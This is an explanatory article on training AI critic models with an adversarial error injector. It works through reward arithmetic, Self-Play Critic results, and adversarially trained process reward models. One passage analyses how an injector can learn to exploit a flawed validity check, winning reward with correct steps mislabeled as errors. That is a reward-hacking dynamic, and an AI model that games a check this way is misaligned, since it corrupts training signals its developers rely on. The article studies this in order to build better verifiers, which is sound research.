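# Does an improving error injector give a critic a useful curriculum?

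## How a model that plants errors sets the difficulty of a critic's training

A critic is a model that checks a piece of work, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a computer program, for errors and often points out where they are. Developers use critics to help people check AI output, to steer a system away from wrong steps while it works, and to supply rewards when training other models. A critic learns from examples of work labeled right or wrong, and one way to make such examples is to deliberately add errors to correct work. An error injector is a model that adds these errors. Training rewards the injector when the critic misses an error and rewards the critic when it catches one. As the injector improves, its errors should become subtler, which would give the critic a curriculum, meaning training material that gets harder as the learner improves.

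### Why developers plant errors

Natural errors, which people or models make in ordinary work, are expensive to label. Finding a mistake in a strong model's reasoning takes an expert, and the labels become outdated because the next model makes different mistakes. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for single steps of mathematical reasoning, and they add that a step, unlike a final answer, has no answer key.

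Whoever plants an error knows which line is wrong, so the error comes already labeled. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used this to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Paid contractors added bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes, so that a grader could check each critique against a known bug. On unedited code, graders agreed with one another less and the resulting critics were worse. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI updated that critic twice during the work, so the contractors were in effect a human error injector working against a critic that improved in two steps.

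Software can plant errors far more cheaply than contractors can, but a fixed stock of them eventually stops teaching the critic. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors as "often patterned and superficial", which lets a model learn the pattern instead of learning to check. A varied stock stays useful for longer but eventually has the same problem. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale training of language models, reports that the number of problems a model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, and the method learns nothing from such problems. An injector that trains alongside the critic should replace errors that are no longer useful with new ones.

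### One round of the game

Suppose a baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 17 eggs. A language model finds the number remaining in two steps, 5 × 12 = 60 and then 60 − 17 = 43. A round in the style of Chen and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The injector receives the problem and the correct steps, and rewrites the second one: "Seventeen eggs take up two boxes, so three boxes remain, which is 36 eggs." The rewrite overlooks the seven eggs still in the second box.
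2. A validity check, independent of the critic, tests whether the new step really is wrong. Chen and colleagues have a solver model finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do.
3. The critic reads the problem, the first step and the altered second step, then writes a short analysis and a verdict. Its training also includes untouched correct steps, because otherwise "wrong" would be the right verdict every time.
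4. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the injector −1. If it misses, the rewards swap. The injector also earns −1 when its step fails the validity check.
5. A training algorithm updates one or both models from these rewards, and the next round starts with the new versions.

The validity check depends on the kind of work. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) accept a bug if the damaged program still runs but fails at least one unit test, a small program that compares actual behaviour with expected behaviour. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use rules to compare an altered mathematical step with a reference solution, checking features such as its numbers and the order of its operations.

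### Learning from a win or a loss

The reward of +1 or −1 carries very little information and does not show what was wrong with the critic's analysis. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn from rewards, works around this by comparing attempts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so eight attempts at one altered step can end in different verdicts. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually some average reward, from the reward of each attempt. It then makes attempts above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable.

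Group-relative training, whose standard form is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one task and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts catch the error, with rewards of +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each catch then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so the update pushes strongly toward each catch and more weakly away from each miss. Zou and colleagues train both their injector and their detector this way, using groups of eight.

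When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group, called a silent group, has no effect on the model. This happens whether the critic caught the error all eight times or missed it all eight times. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) states that the method learns from a prompt only when the rewards in its group differ.

### Why a detection rate near one half teaches most

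Call the critic's detection rate on a given planted error p: the share of its attempts that catch it. Score a catch as 1 and a miss as 0, and let the baseline be p. An attempt then lies 1 − p above the baseline with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, which is the variance of the reward, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at p = 0.5. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains an agent on tasks from an adaptive simulator, proves that the expected squared size of the update lies between two constant multiples of this variance, provided that successes and failures do not differ too much in how strongly they move the model's weights. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds the same peak for a simplified version of GRPO.

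Silent groups are a second reason to favor intermediate difficulty. All eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so a group is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p = 1/2.

| Detection rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
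| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The table is symmetric around 50%, so an error that the critic catches 90% of the time is as informative, by these measures, as one that it catches 10% of the time. The peak is also broad. Dividing by the standard deviation flattens it further, because the total weight on the k successful attempts in a group of m becomes proportional to √(k(m − k)), as *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out. By that formula, a group with one catch in eight still carries about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group. The catch rate can therefore be far from 50% without much loss of training signal, so long as it stays away from 0% and 100%.

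Experiments on solving mathematics problems roughly support this. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on problems of medium difficulty gave all three models their best average scores, but by less than one point over training on the full set. Training only on hard problems lowered the averages by 1.07 to 11.24 points. But p(1 − p) describes the strength of the signal at one moment, and the best schedule for a whole training run can differ. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving on to moderately harder problems beat staying at medium difficulty throughout, but that moving to even harder ones reduced performance.

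The win-or-lose reward gives the injector +1 for each error the critic misses, so the injector does best when the critic catches none. Only the critic's own progress raises the detection rate, and nothing in the reward keeps that rate at an intermediate level. The critic catches no errors if the injector improves much faster than it does, and catches all of them if the injector lags behind. In both cases, all the critic's attempts in a group earn the same reward, which provides no training signal. Some experiments therefore reward the injector when the critic succeeds at a chosen rate.

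### How the curriculum can fail

Planted errors can be too easy. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a model simply asked to introduce bugs tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These changes taught the opposing model little.

Other errors are too hard for now, though the critic sometimes catches them. At a detection rate of 0.01, all eight attempts in a group miss the error 92% of the time, which leaves no training signal. With 64 attempts, the chance that a group contains both catches and misses rises to about 47%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) builds on this by giving more attempts to harder prompts, which training with a fixed group size would usually discard. More attempts do not help with an error that is impossible to catch, such as a changed date in a summary when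 the critic never sees the original document.

Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. Even the bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted by hand were more severe on average than those in ordinary model output, and harder for people to spot. An injector under training can drift further from natural errors each round, because neither its reward nor a typical validity check measures realism. The critic may then become expert in a narrow family of artificial mistakes. Imitating natural errors does not guarantee success either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) modelled its planted errors on the mistakes that each base model tended to make, but they still failed to elicit self-correction.

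The most troublesome failure is a planted "error" that is actually correct. Suppose the injector rewrites the egg calculation as "three full boxes and seven loose eggs remain, which makes 43", which is true. If the validity check wrongly accepts this step as an error, a critic that correctly approves it loses a point and the injector gains one. These are the same rewards that a well-hidden mistake would produce, so the rewards alone can't distinguish the two. The check that Chen and colleagues use could let such a step through if its odd wording made the solver go wrong every time.

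The problem gets worse as the critic improves, because correct steps mislabeled as errors make up more of the injector's wins. Suppose 1,000 altered steps pass the check, but 50 of them are actually correct. A critic that catches 90% of the real errors and approves all the correct steps misses 95 errors, and its 50 correct approvals also count as misses. About a third of the injector's wins then come from correct steps. If the critic improves to 99%, it misses only about 10 real errors, but the same 50 approvals still count as misses. Correct steps then account for about five in six wins, and training pushes the injector to produce more of them.

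Audits of existing training data show the same concentration of faulty items among the tasks a model fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks with hidden tests. Of the tasks their base model never solved in eight tries, 74% had a test that rejects correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, collected questions about images that a model had apparently answered wrongly. A hand check of 100 found 45 clear mistakes by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Training on the unchecked failures lowered accuracy on a separate test from 87.4% to 80.8%, while training on failures that had passed a check raised it to 92.4%.

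Neither audit involved an injector. Training one adds pressure to find whatever the validity check gets wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals, concludes that faults like these, which a model can learn to trigger, do the most harm because they lead to plateaus or collapse, while random mistakes in the reward mostly slow learning.

Group-relative training partly protects the critic from correct steps mislabeled as errors. If the critic approves such a step in all eight attempts, the attempts earn equal rewards and don't update the critic. This wastes computation but does the critic no other harm, although the injector still collects its reward. If the critic flags the step in, say, three of eight attempts, the update makes false alarms more likely. Discarding every error that the critic never catches leaves these mixed groups in place. In the SWE-Gym audit,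 dropping the never-solved tasks would have removed only 4% of the mixed groups that came from flawed tasks.

### How to tell whether either model is improving

The simplest measure is the injector's win rate against the current critic, which is the share of the injector's valid errors that the critic misses. It shows whether the game is balanced, but it is a poor measure of progress, as these invented figures for one round of training illustrate.

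| Injector's win rate | Critic before the round | Critic after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Injector before the round | 40% | 20% |
| Injector after the round | 60% | 40% |

Both models improved, even though the current injector's win rate against the current critic was 40% both before and after training. A frozen-opponent test reveals the improvement by playing successive versions of one model against a fixed, stored version of the other. The injector's win rate against the old critic rises from 40% to 60%, and the critic's miss rate against the old injector falls from 40% to 20%. Cross-play tests every stored version of each model against every stored version of the other. It can also reveal a critic that beats the newest injector but can no longer catch an older one's errors.

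All of these measures test the two models only against each other, and the models can improve at that game without improving at anything else. Choi and colleagues tested each model against frozen opponents and saw both improve, but performance on human-made bugs rose early and later fell. A critic's practical value depends on its accuracy on natural errors, and the test has to include correct work. On DeltaBench, a collection of reasoning steps with human labels, Chen and colleagues found that the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 95% of the wrong steps but accepted only 3.3% of the right ones.

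### Detecting an error and repairing one

Several of the most informative experiments train a repairer, a model that must fix a planted bug, instead of a critic. The argument about p(1 − p) still applies, with the solve rate, the share of attempts that fix the bug, replacing the detection rate. But a repairer is told from the start that something is broken. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues it also reads the output of the failed tests, and in those of Wei and colleagues it receives tests that specify the behaviour to restore. Because a repairer never has to decide whether the work is sound, it cannot raise a false alarm, so these experiments cannot show how well a critic would avoid false alarms.

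A critic can also succeed by guessing, whereas a repairer is unlikely to produce a working program by chance. A critic that answers "right" or "wrong" at random has a detection rate of 0.5, where the training signal should be strongest, although it has detected nothing. Asking it to locate the error makes lucky guesses less likely. Restoring the original code also fixes every valid bug, but a critic's input may lack the evidence it needs.

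A low solve rate can mean that the repairer failed to find the bug, or that it found the bug but could not write the fix. The rate can also depend heavily on how much help the repairer gets. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 faulty programs from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and it repaired 17.3% of them without the test output and 50.4% with it. On bugs that people had written, it repaired 67.7% with or without the test output.

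## Self-Play Critic: two rounds on mathematical reasoning steps

The round with the egg boxes follows the rules of Self-Play Critic, a system that Chen and colleagues built to judge single steps of mathematical reasoning. The system trains a critic rather than a repairer, so its tests can count false alarms as well as missed errors. Chen and colleagues also tried the most natural second round, in which the updated injector plays the updated critic, but the resulting critic was worse than the previous one. They attribute this to a mismatch in skill, with the injector too weak for the critic to learn from. Their results are consistent with that explanation and with several others.

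### Teaching each model its role

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Chen and colleagues first trained each copy for its role by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They drew the examples from PRM800K, an OpenAI collection of 800,000 model-written reasoning steps labeled by people.

PRM800K contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 received such pairs and explained how to turn the right step into the wrong one, choosing among five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The injector learned from 13,000 of these explanations. For the critic, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques of labeled steps, and a GPT-4 model shortened them. Chen and colleagues kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the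 human labels. Both the injector and the critic therefore depend on existing human labels, although the self-play that follows requires no additional labeling by people.

One of the paper's examples asks for the binary number 1011001 in base 4. The correct last step joins the digits into 1121. The injector picked a calculation error and wrote 11121, with an extra 1, and the critic caught it.

### Collecting a round of data

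Three solver models with 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote solutions to PRM800K's training problems. Chen and colleagues dropped the problems a solver failed on all four tries, and took about 90% of the training data from problems it solved once or twice. This fixes the difficulty of the problems in advance, so only the difficulty of the errors can change from round to round.

The injector then altered one randomly chosen step from each correct solution. Chen and colleagues wanted clean labels, so they gave the validity check strict thresholds of 75% for the original step and zero for the altered one. The check also discards every error from which the solver recovers even once, so the critic trains only on mistakes that lead the solver to a wrong answer every time.

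Training is offline, which means that Chen and colleagues first collected a stock of attempts and then trained on the stored copies. The injector's stock for each round held 6,000 altered steps in a 1:1:1 mix:

- 2,000 that failed the validity check (reward −1);
- 2,000 that passed it but did not fool the critic (−1);
- 2,000 that passed it and fooled the critic (+1).

The average reward in this mix is −1/3. Subtracting it gives each success a weight of +4/3 and each failure a weight of −2/3, before a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. Without the fixed mix, successes would be very rare. Chen and colleagues found that about 21.5% of the first injector's altered steps were valid and about 20.6% of those fooled the first critic, so only about 4 in 100 altered steps were valid and fooled the critic.

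The critic's first-round data consisted of 6,400 verdicts, half of them right and half wrong, on a mix of altered and unaltered steps. Chen and colleagues used the average reward across all samples as the baseline, which is zero for an even split. With this baseline alone, an error that the critic catches on every try could still train the model to repeat those catches. In group-relative training, the same error would provide no training signal because every try would earn the same reward.

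The critic wrote four critiques for each valid error. When the verdicts disagreed, Chen and colleagues paired a correct critique with an incorrect one for training. An error that the critic caught on all four tries, or missed on all four, gives no pair, so pairing leaves out the same kind of error that gives no training signal in group-relative training. A critic trained on these pairs scored 76.8% after the first round, and one trained without them scored 75.0%.

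### Scores after each round

Those scores come from ProcessBench, a test made of natural errors, in which people marked the mistakes in solutions by 12 language models. Chen and colleagues took 1,700 wrong steps and 1,700 right ones from it. In the table below, the number after "Critic" is how many rounds of data it was trained on, and each column except the last is one of the test's four problem sets.

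| Accuracy on ProcessBench (%) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 64.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| Critic 0 (imitation only) | 78.0 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 70.8 |
| Critic 1 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Critic 2 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 |

Imitation, before any game took place, produced 8.0 points of the 14.9-point total gain, more than half. The first round added 6.0 points and the second 0.9. The first round's gain is solid, and it took the critic past DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (75.2%), the model whose critiques it had learned to imitate. So the critic learned something from the game that it had not learned from imitation.

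The second round's gain of 0.9 points is much less certain. Sampling only 3,400 test steps gives each average a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain could easily be luck. On Omni-MATH, where all the critics do worst, the score fell by 1.1 points.

One example partly illustrates what changed between Critic 0 and Critic 2. The problem is to find positive whole numbers k₁ to kₙ that add up to 5n − 4 and whose reciprocals add up to 1. The solution tries n = 1 and correctly finds k₁ = 1, but then rejects it even though 1/1 = 1. Critic 0 approved the rejection, citing a rule about distinct denominators that isn't in the problem. Critic 2 flagged the rejection as a logical error.

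### The round that made the critic worse

In their first attempt at a second round, Chen and colleagues set Injector 1 against Critic 1, the two models from the first round. They then trained the critic again on a mix of the new and old data. Its score on ProcessBench dropped from 76.8% to 72.0%, only 1.2 points above Critic 0. The version without paired samples also fell, from 75.0% to 71.6%.

In that game, Injector 1 fooled Critic 1 only 13.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that the contest was too one-sided to teach the critic anything new, and compared it to chess, where people improve by playing opponents of similar strength. They therefore set Injector 1 against the older Critic 0, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on data from this game and the first round produced Critic 2, which scored 77.7%.

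They also tested every injector against the two earlier critics, which amounts to a small cross-play table.

| | Altered steps that are valid errors | Valid errors that fool Critic 0 | Valid errors that fool Critic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Injector 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Injector 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

Both models improved in the first round. Injector 1 fooled Critic 0 far more often than Injector 0 had, and Critic 1 missed far fewer of Injector 0's errors than Critic 0 had. But the critic's improvement offset most of the injector's. Training raised the injector's win rate by 11.9 points against Critic 0 but only 1.1 points against Critic 1. Critic 1 caught 86.8% of Injector 1's errors without having trained on them. Injector 1 had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses in Critic 0 that Critic 1 no longer had.

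In the second round, the injector's win rate against Critic 0, the share of its valid errors that Critic 0 missed, fell slightly from 32.5% to 30.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the win rate as rising from 20.6% to 30.3%, which is true of the first and last versions but omits the peak. Injector 2 did produce valid errors more often than Injector 1. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all altered steps that were both valid and missed by Critic 0, which rose across the three versions from 4.4% to 8.3% to 10.2%.

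Validity improved because the reward included it. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Injector 1 without the steps that had failed the validity check, so it learned only from valid errors, including both those that had fooled the critic and those that had not. Only 12.1% of that injector's altered steps were valid, compared with 21.5% for Injector 0 before any game. It was no better at deception, with a win rate of 19.6% against Critic 0 and 8.7% against Critic 1. Its training set held no examples of failed alterations, so training did not discourage them. A validity check that only filters the critic's training data would keep most of these invalid steps away from the critic, but the injector would go on producing them, so the check has to affect the injector's reward as well.

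### Is balance the explanation?

The win rates in the table make the critic's results hard to explain simply by how evenly matched it was with the injector. In the first round, Injector 0 fooled Critic 0 only 20.6% of the time, yet the critic gained more from that one-sided game than from any later one. It then lost 4.8 points after the game with a 13.2% injector win rate and gained 0.9 after the one with a 32.5% rate. If balance decides the outcome, a difference of about seven points in the win rate separates the best round from a harmful one.

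A weak training signal should also slow a critic's learning, not make the critic worse. The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is about half as large in the 13.2% game as in the 32.5% game (0.11 against 0.22). The supply of paired samples shrinks by a similar factor. If all errors were equally hard, four critiques would include both a catch and a miss for 43% of errors in the first game and 78% in the second. Differences in difficulty between errors lower both figures. Useful data is therefore scarcer, but Chen and colleagues could have made up for that by generating more errors. The weaker signal doesn't explain why the critic lost most of what it had gained.

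Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples at the expense of the general skill. A one-sided game could cause this if it yields few distinct misses and the critic sees each one too often. A different feature of the experiment, unrelated to which models played each other, could also cause it.

Chen and colleagues trained Critic 2 from Critic 0, not from Critic 1, on the pooled data from both rounds, 13,200 samples in all. Their code page also describes going straight from the round 0 critic to the round 2 critic. They do not state the starting point for the run that ended at 72.0%. If that run continued from Critic 1, the critic trained on the first round's data twice, which invites overfitting regardless of the new game's balance. In that case, restarting from Critic 0 would be what actually fixed the problem.

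The two runs also differ in which critics wrote the training attempts. Critic 0 wrote all the attempts in the pool that produced Critic 2, so the model learned from its own right and wrong verdicts. In the run that failed, Critic 0 wrote the first-round attempts and Critic 1 wrote the second-round ones, so part of the data came from a different model whichever critic the run started from. The training method corrects for this by weighting each attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the model that wrote it, but this correction becomes unreliable as the two models become more different.

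Another possible explanation is that some correct steps pass the validity check as errors. These mislabeled steps make up a larger share of the misses as a critic improves, so Critic 1's misses may have been less reliable than Critic 0's. Pairing roughly tests this, because it excludes any step that the critic approves on all four tries. If mislabeled steps were the main problem, the critic should have lost more without pairing than with it. It lost 3.4 points without pairing and 4.8 with it, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

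Critic 2 also trained on about twice as many samples as Critic 1, and no comparison critic trained on 13,200 samples from Injector 0 alone. The extra data, rather than the improved injector, might therefore explain the small gain in the second round.

Two more training runs would do much to separate these explanations. One would start from Critic 0 and use the first round's data together with the data from the 13.2% game. If it also ended near 72%, restarting could not explain Critic 2's recovery. The other would start from Critic 0 and use twice as much data from the fixed Injector 0. If it reached 77.7%, the updated injector would have added nothing. Chen and colleagues report neither run, and they give only one score per setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated. They have released the pooled data and the critics from rounds 0 and 2, which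 is enough to repeat the last step. Testing the claim about balance would first require rebuilding the injectors and Critic 1.

The overfitting and restart explanations matter because they call for different remedies than an imbalance between the players does. If the players are unbalanced, developers should hold the stronger one back or train the weaker one more. If the cause is stale or repeated data, they should collect fresh attempts from the current critic and avoid reusing old ones.

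Even if Chen and colleagues are right about balance, their solution would work for only a limited number of rounds. Playing against an older critic makes the game balanced again, and keeping the earlier data provides a very small pool of past opponents. But the resulting data show what the older critic misses. Critic 1 already caught 86.8% of Injector 1's errors, so many of the errors that Critic 0 missed, which made the game look balanced, were ones Critic 1 could catch. With each further round, Critic 0's misses would show less about what the latest critic still needs to learn. Injector 2 fooled Critic 1 only 14.8% of the time, so another round of training had barely improved the injector's results against that critic. Chen and colleagues did not report how Injector 2 performed against Critic 2, and they stopped after two rounds.

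### Fewer errors caught behind a rising average

Each critic in these experiments gets a single accuracy figure on ProcessBench, which combines its ability to catch wrong steps with its ability to accept right ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses the same benchmark but scores critics separately on flawed and fully correct solutions. It asks a critic to name the first wrong step in a complete solution, or to report that there is none. Chen and colleagues instead cut each solution off at one step and ask whether that step is right, so random guessing would score 50%.

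The paper does report both abilities on two other tests. One consists of 1,341 pairs of steps from the PRM800K test set. The other, DeltaBench, contains long reasoning from models such as R1 and QwQ. The table shows recall, the share of steps of each kind that the critic judged correctly.

| | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | PRM800K: right steps accepted | PRM800K: average | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: right steps accepted | DeltaBench: average |
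|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 0 | 74.2% | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.0% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
| Critic 1 | 86.1% | 59.4% | 72.8% | 49.3% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| Critic 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% | 60.5% |

On DeltaBench the average rose in both rounds, and Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that a critic trained on short solutions can handle long ones. But Critic 2 caught only 52.8% of the errors, down from 64.0% for Critic 0. Half of the test's 1,542 steps are wrong, so Critic 2 missed about 86 more errors. The average still rose because it accepted about 172 more of the right steps. Chen and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two recalls, which is low if either recall is low. It rose from 53.5% to 59.5% because Critic 0 had accepted so few of the right steps.

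The improvement in the average is still real. Critic 0 flagged 64.0% of the wrong steps and 54.1% of the right ones, so its verdicts carried little information. Critic 2 flagged 52.8% and 31.8%, a much wider gap. It was better at telling wrong steps from right ones, but it flagged fewer of both. For a critic meant to find errors, the drop in wrong steps flagged outweighed the improvement in telling them apart.

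The first round moved the critic in opposite directions on the two tests. On PRM800K, Critic 1 flagged more steps than Critic 0, both wrong and right, and its average barely changed. On DeltaBench, it flagged fewer of both. A general change in strictness can't produce both results. Training on altered short steps may have made the critic more likely to flag short steps that resemble them and less likely to flag the long, exploratory steps in DeltaBench. The injector altered only steps from ordinary Qwen and Llama models, so the critic never trained on planted errors in that longer style. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. The second round reversed much of the shift on PRM800K but little of it on DeltaBench.

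Averages can hide an even larger imbalance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a process reward model (one that scores each step of a solution), averaged 58.5% on DeltaBench, almost the same as Critic 1. But it caught only 26.8% of the wrong steps, while accepting 90.1% of the right ones.

Which critic is better depends on how it will be used and how common errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong and that the DeltaBench rates hold. Critic 0 would catch 32 of the errors and raise 514 false alarms, while Critic 2 would catch 26 and raise 302. Someone who must check every alarm might prefer Critic 2, but someone who can easily recheck flagged steps would prefer Critic 0.

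Chen and colleagues tested their critic in a task where a false alarm only adds some computation. The critic checked each step as a solver wrote a solution, and the solver rewrote any flagged step up to five times. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning of the kind found in DeltaBench, improved from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the harder AIME2024 competition. Chen and colleagues report these results for only one version of the critic, so it is unclear how much self-play contributed.

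## Adversarially trained process reward models: unequal rewards and continuous updates

Chen and colleagues trained their critic on large stored batches of attempts, one batch per round. Juneja and colleagues alternated between training the injector and the critic every few updates, and they changed the injector's reward so that caught errors carried no penalty. Their critic helped other models solve more problems than critics trained on fixed data did, though the gain was smaller than the paper claims. It also kept missing one kind of error, which the injector seems to have rarely produced.

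### Scoring steps instead of answers

A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a solution, usually by giving the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and everything written so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when these scores are used as rewards to train a solver, and they favor steps that merely look plausible, the solver may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

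Training such a critic normally takes solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) stops at the first wrong step because it can be unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. Another method, which needs no human labels, judges a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer, much like the validity check of Chen and colleagues. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how this method overrates wrong steps when the model later corrects itself and underrates right steps when it later makes a mistake. ReST-MCTS, the strongest trained rival in the experiments of Juneja and colleagues, relies on final answers in this way. An error injector needs neither human labels nor repeated completions, but it needs a validity check.

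### A caught error costs the injector nothing

Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The injector rewrites steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the two models earn these rewards:

| Injector's step | Critic's verdict | Injector's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Right | −1 | +1 |
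| Right | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Chen and colleagues gave their injector −1 both for a caught error and for a step that contained no error. To compare the two rules, let v be the share of rewrites that are real errors, and m the share of those errors that the critic misses. The injector's average reward is then

- Chen and colleagues: vm − v(1 − m) − (1 − v) = 2vm − 1;
- Juneja and colleagues: vm − (1 − v) = v(1 + m) − 1.

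If the critic catches every error, m is zero. The first formula then gives −1 whatever the injector does, so the injector gets no learning signal. The second gives v − 1, which rises as more of the rewrites become real errors. The injector can therefore keep learning to produce valid errors, and the critic keeps receiving them.

The change also affects which errors get the highest average reward. Suppose one way of rewriting always produces a real error but fools the critic only 10% of the time. A riskier way produces a real error half the time, and 60% of those fool the critic. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, the riskier way has the higher average reward (−0.4 against −0.8), while under the three-level rule the safer way does (+0.1 against −0.2). The three-level rule thus favors reliable errors over subtle ones, which should help keep the training labels clean but may also make the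 errors easier. Juneja and colleagues did not train an injector under each rule, so this comparison rests on arithmetic, not an experiment. Neither rule specifically rewards an intermediate detection rate.

### Five updates at a time

Training alternates between the two models, updating one for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen. The whole run lasted 5,000 steps, so if these are gradient steps, training switched models about a thousand times. The critic never has to learn from a large batch aimed at a much older version of itself, as the critic did in Chen and colleagues' second round. But frequent switching doesn't keep the models equally skilled if one learns more from five steps than the other.

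Half of the critic's training data is correct reference steps, and half is errors from current and past injectors. The older errors are included so that the critic does not forget how to catch them. The paper and its appendix report no separate test of this, such as training a critic on current errors alone, and do not give the ratio of old errors to new. They report scores only for the finished critic, so the experiment cannot show whether the critic kept improving as the injector did.

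Every correct step in this mixture comes from the MATH reference solutions, while a language model wrote every wrong one, so the critic could also partly learn to recognize the writer instead of the error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids artificially altered steps for a similar reason, warning that they can contain superficial traces for a model to exploit. The adversarial game discourages this shortcut, since an injector that writes like the reference solutions fools such a critic more often. Adding correct steps written by a language model would have been a more direct safeguard.

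### What the convergence theorem assumes

Models trained against each other can cycle, each undoing the other's latest adjustment without either improving. Juneja and colleagues address this risk with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own behavior. They prove that their game has an equilibrium, then argue that optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) approaches it, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. An ordinary update follows the current gradient, the direction in which the model's score improves fastest. OGDA adds the change in the gradient since the previous update, which helps to damp cycling.

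The argument depends on two extra terms in each model's objective, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting version and a bonus for keeping its outputs varied. Together they ensure that each model has a single best policy (the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs) against any fixed opponent.

A single best reply for each player does not guarantee a single equilibrium for the pair. For example, two drivers might each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, with small extra terms of the same kind that favor a coin toss. Each driver has one best reply to any fixed policy of the other, but the game has three equilibria, in which both drivers almost always choose left, both almost always choose right, or each tosses a coin. Ruling out multiple equilibria requires that the extra terms be strong compared with the players' effects on each other's incentives,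 or that those effects cancel, as they do when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The paper does not show that either condition holds in its game, where the rewards do not cancel and both terms have a weight of only 0.01.

The theorem also concerns policies, while training changes network weights. An objective with a single peak in the space of policies can have many local peaks in the space of weights. The proof further assumes exact gradients and simultaneous updates, whereas Juneja and colleagues estimated gradients from small samples and updated the models in turn. They advertise provable convergence on their project page, but acknowledge in a footnote to the paper that gradient training may not find the equilibrium and that they do not claim to have found it.

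At equilibrium, the critic cannot improve its own objective against the particular injector it faces, but it can still be a poor critic. If the injector makes only arithmetic errors, for example, a critic that catches them all but approves every misused theorem can be in equilibrium.

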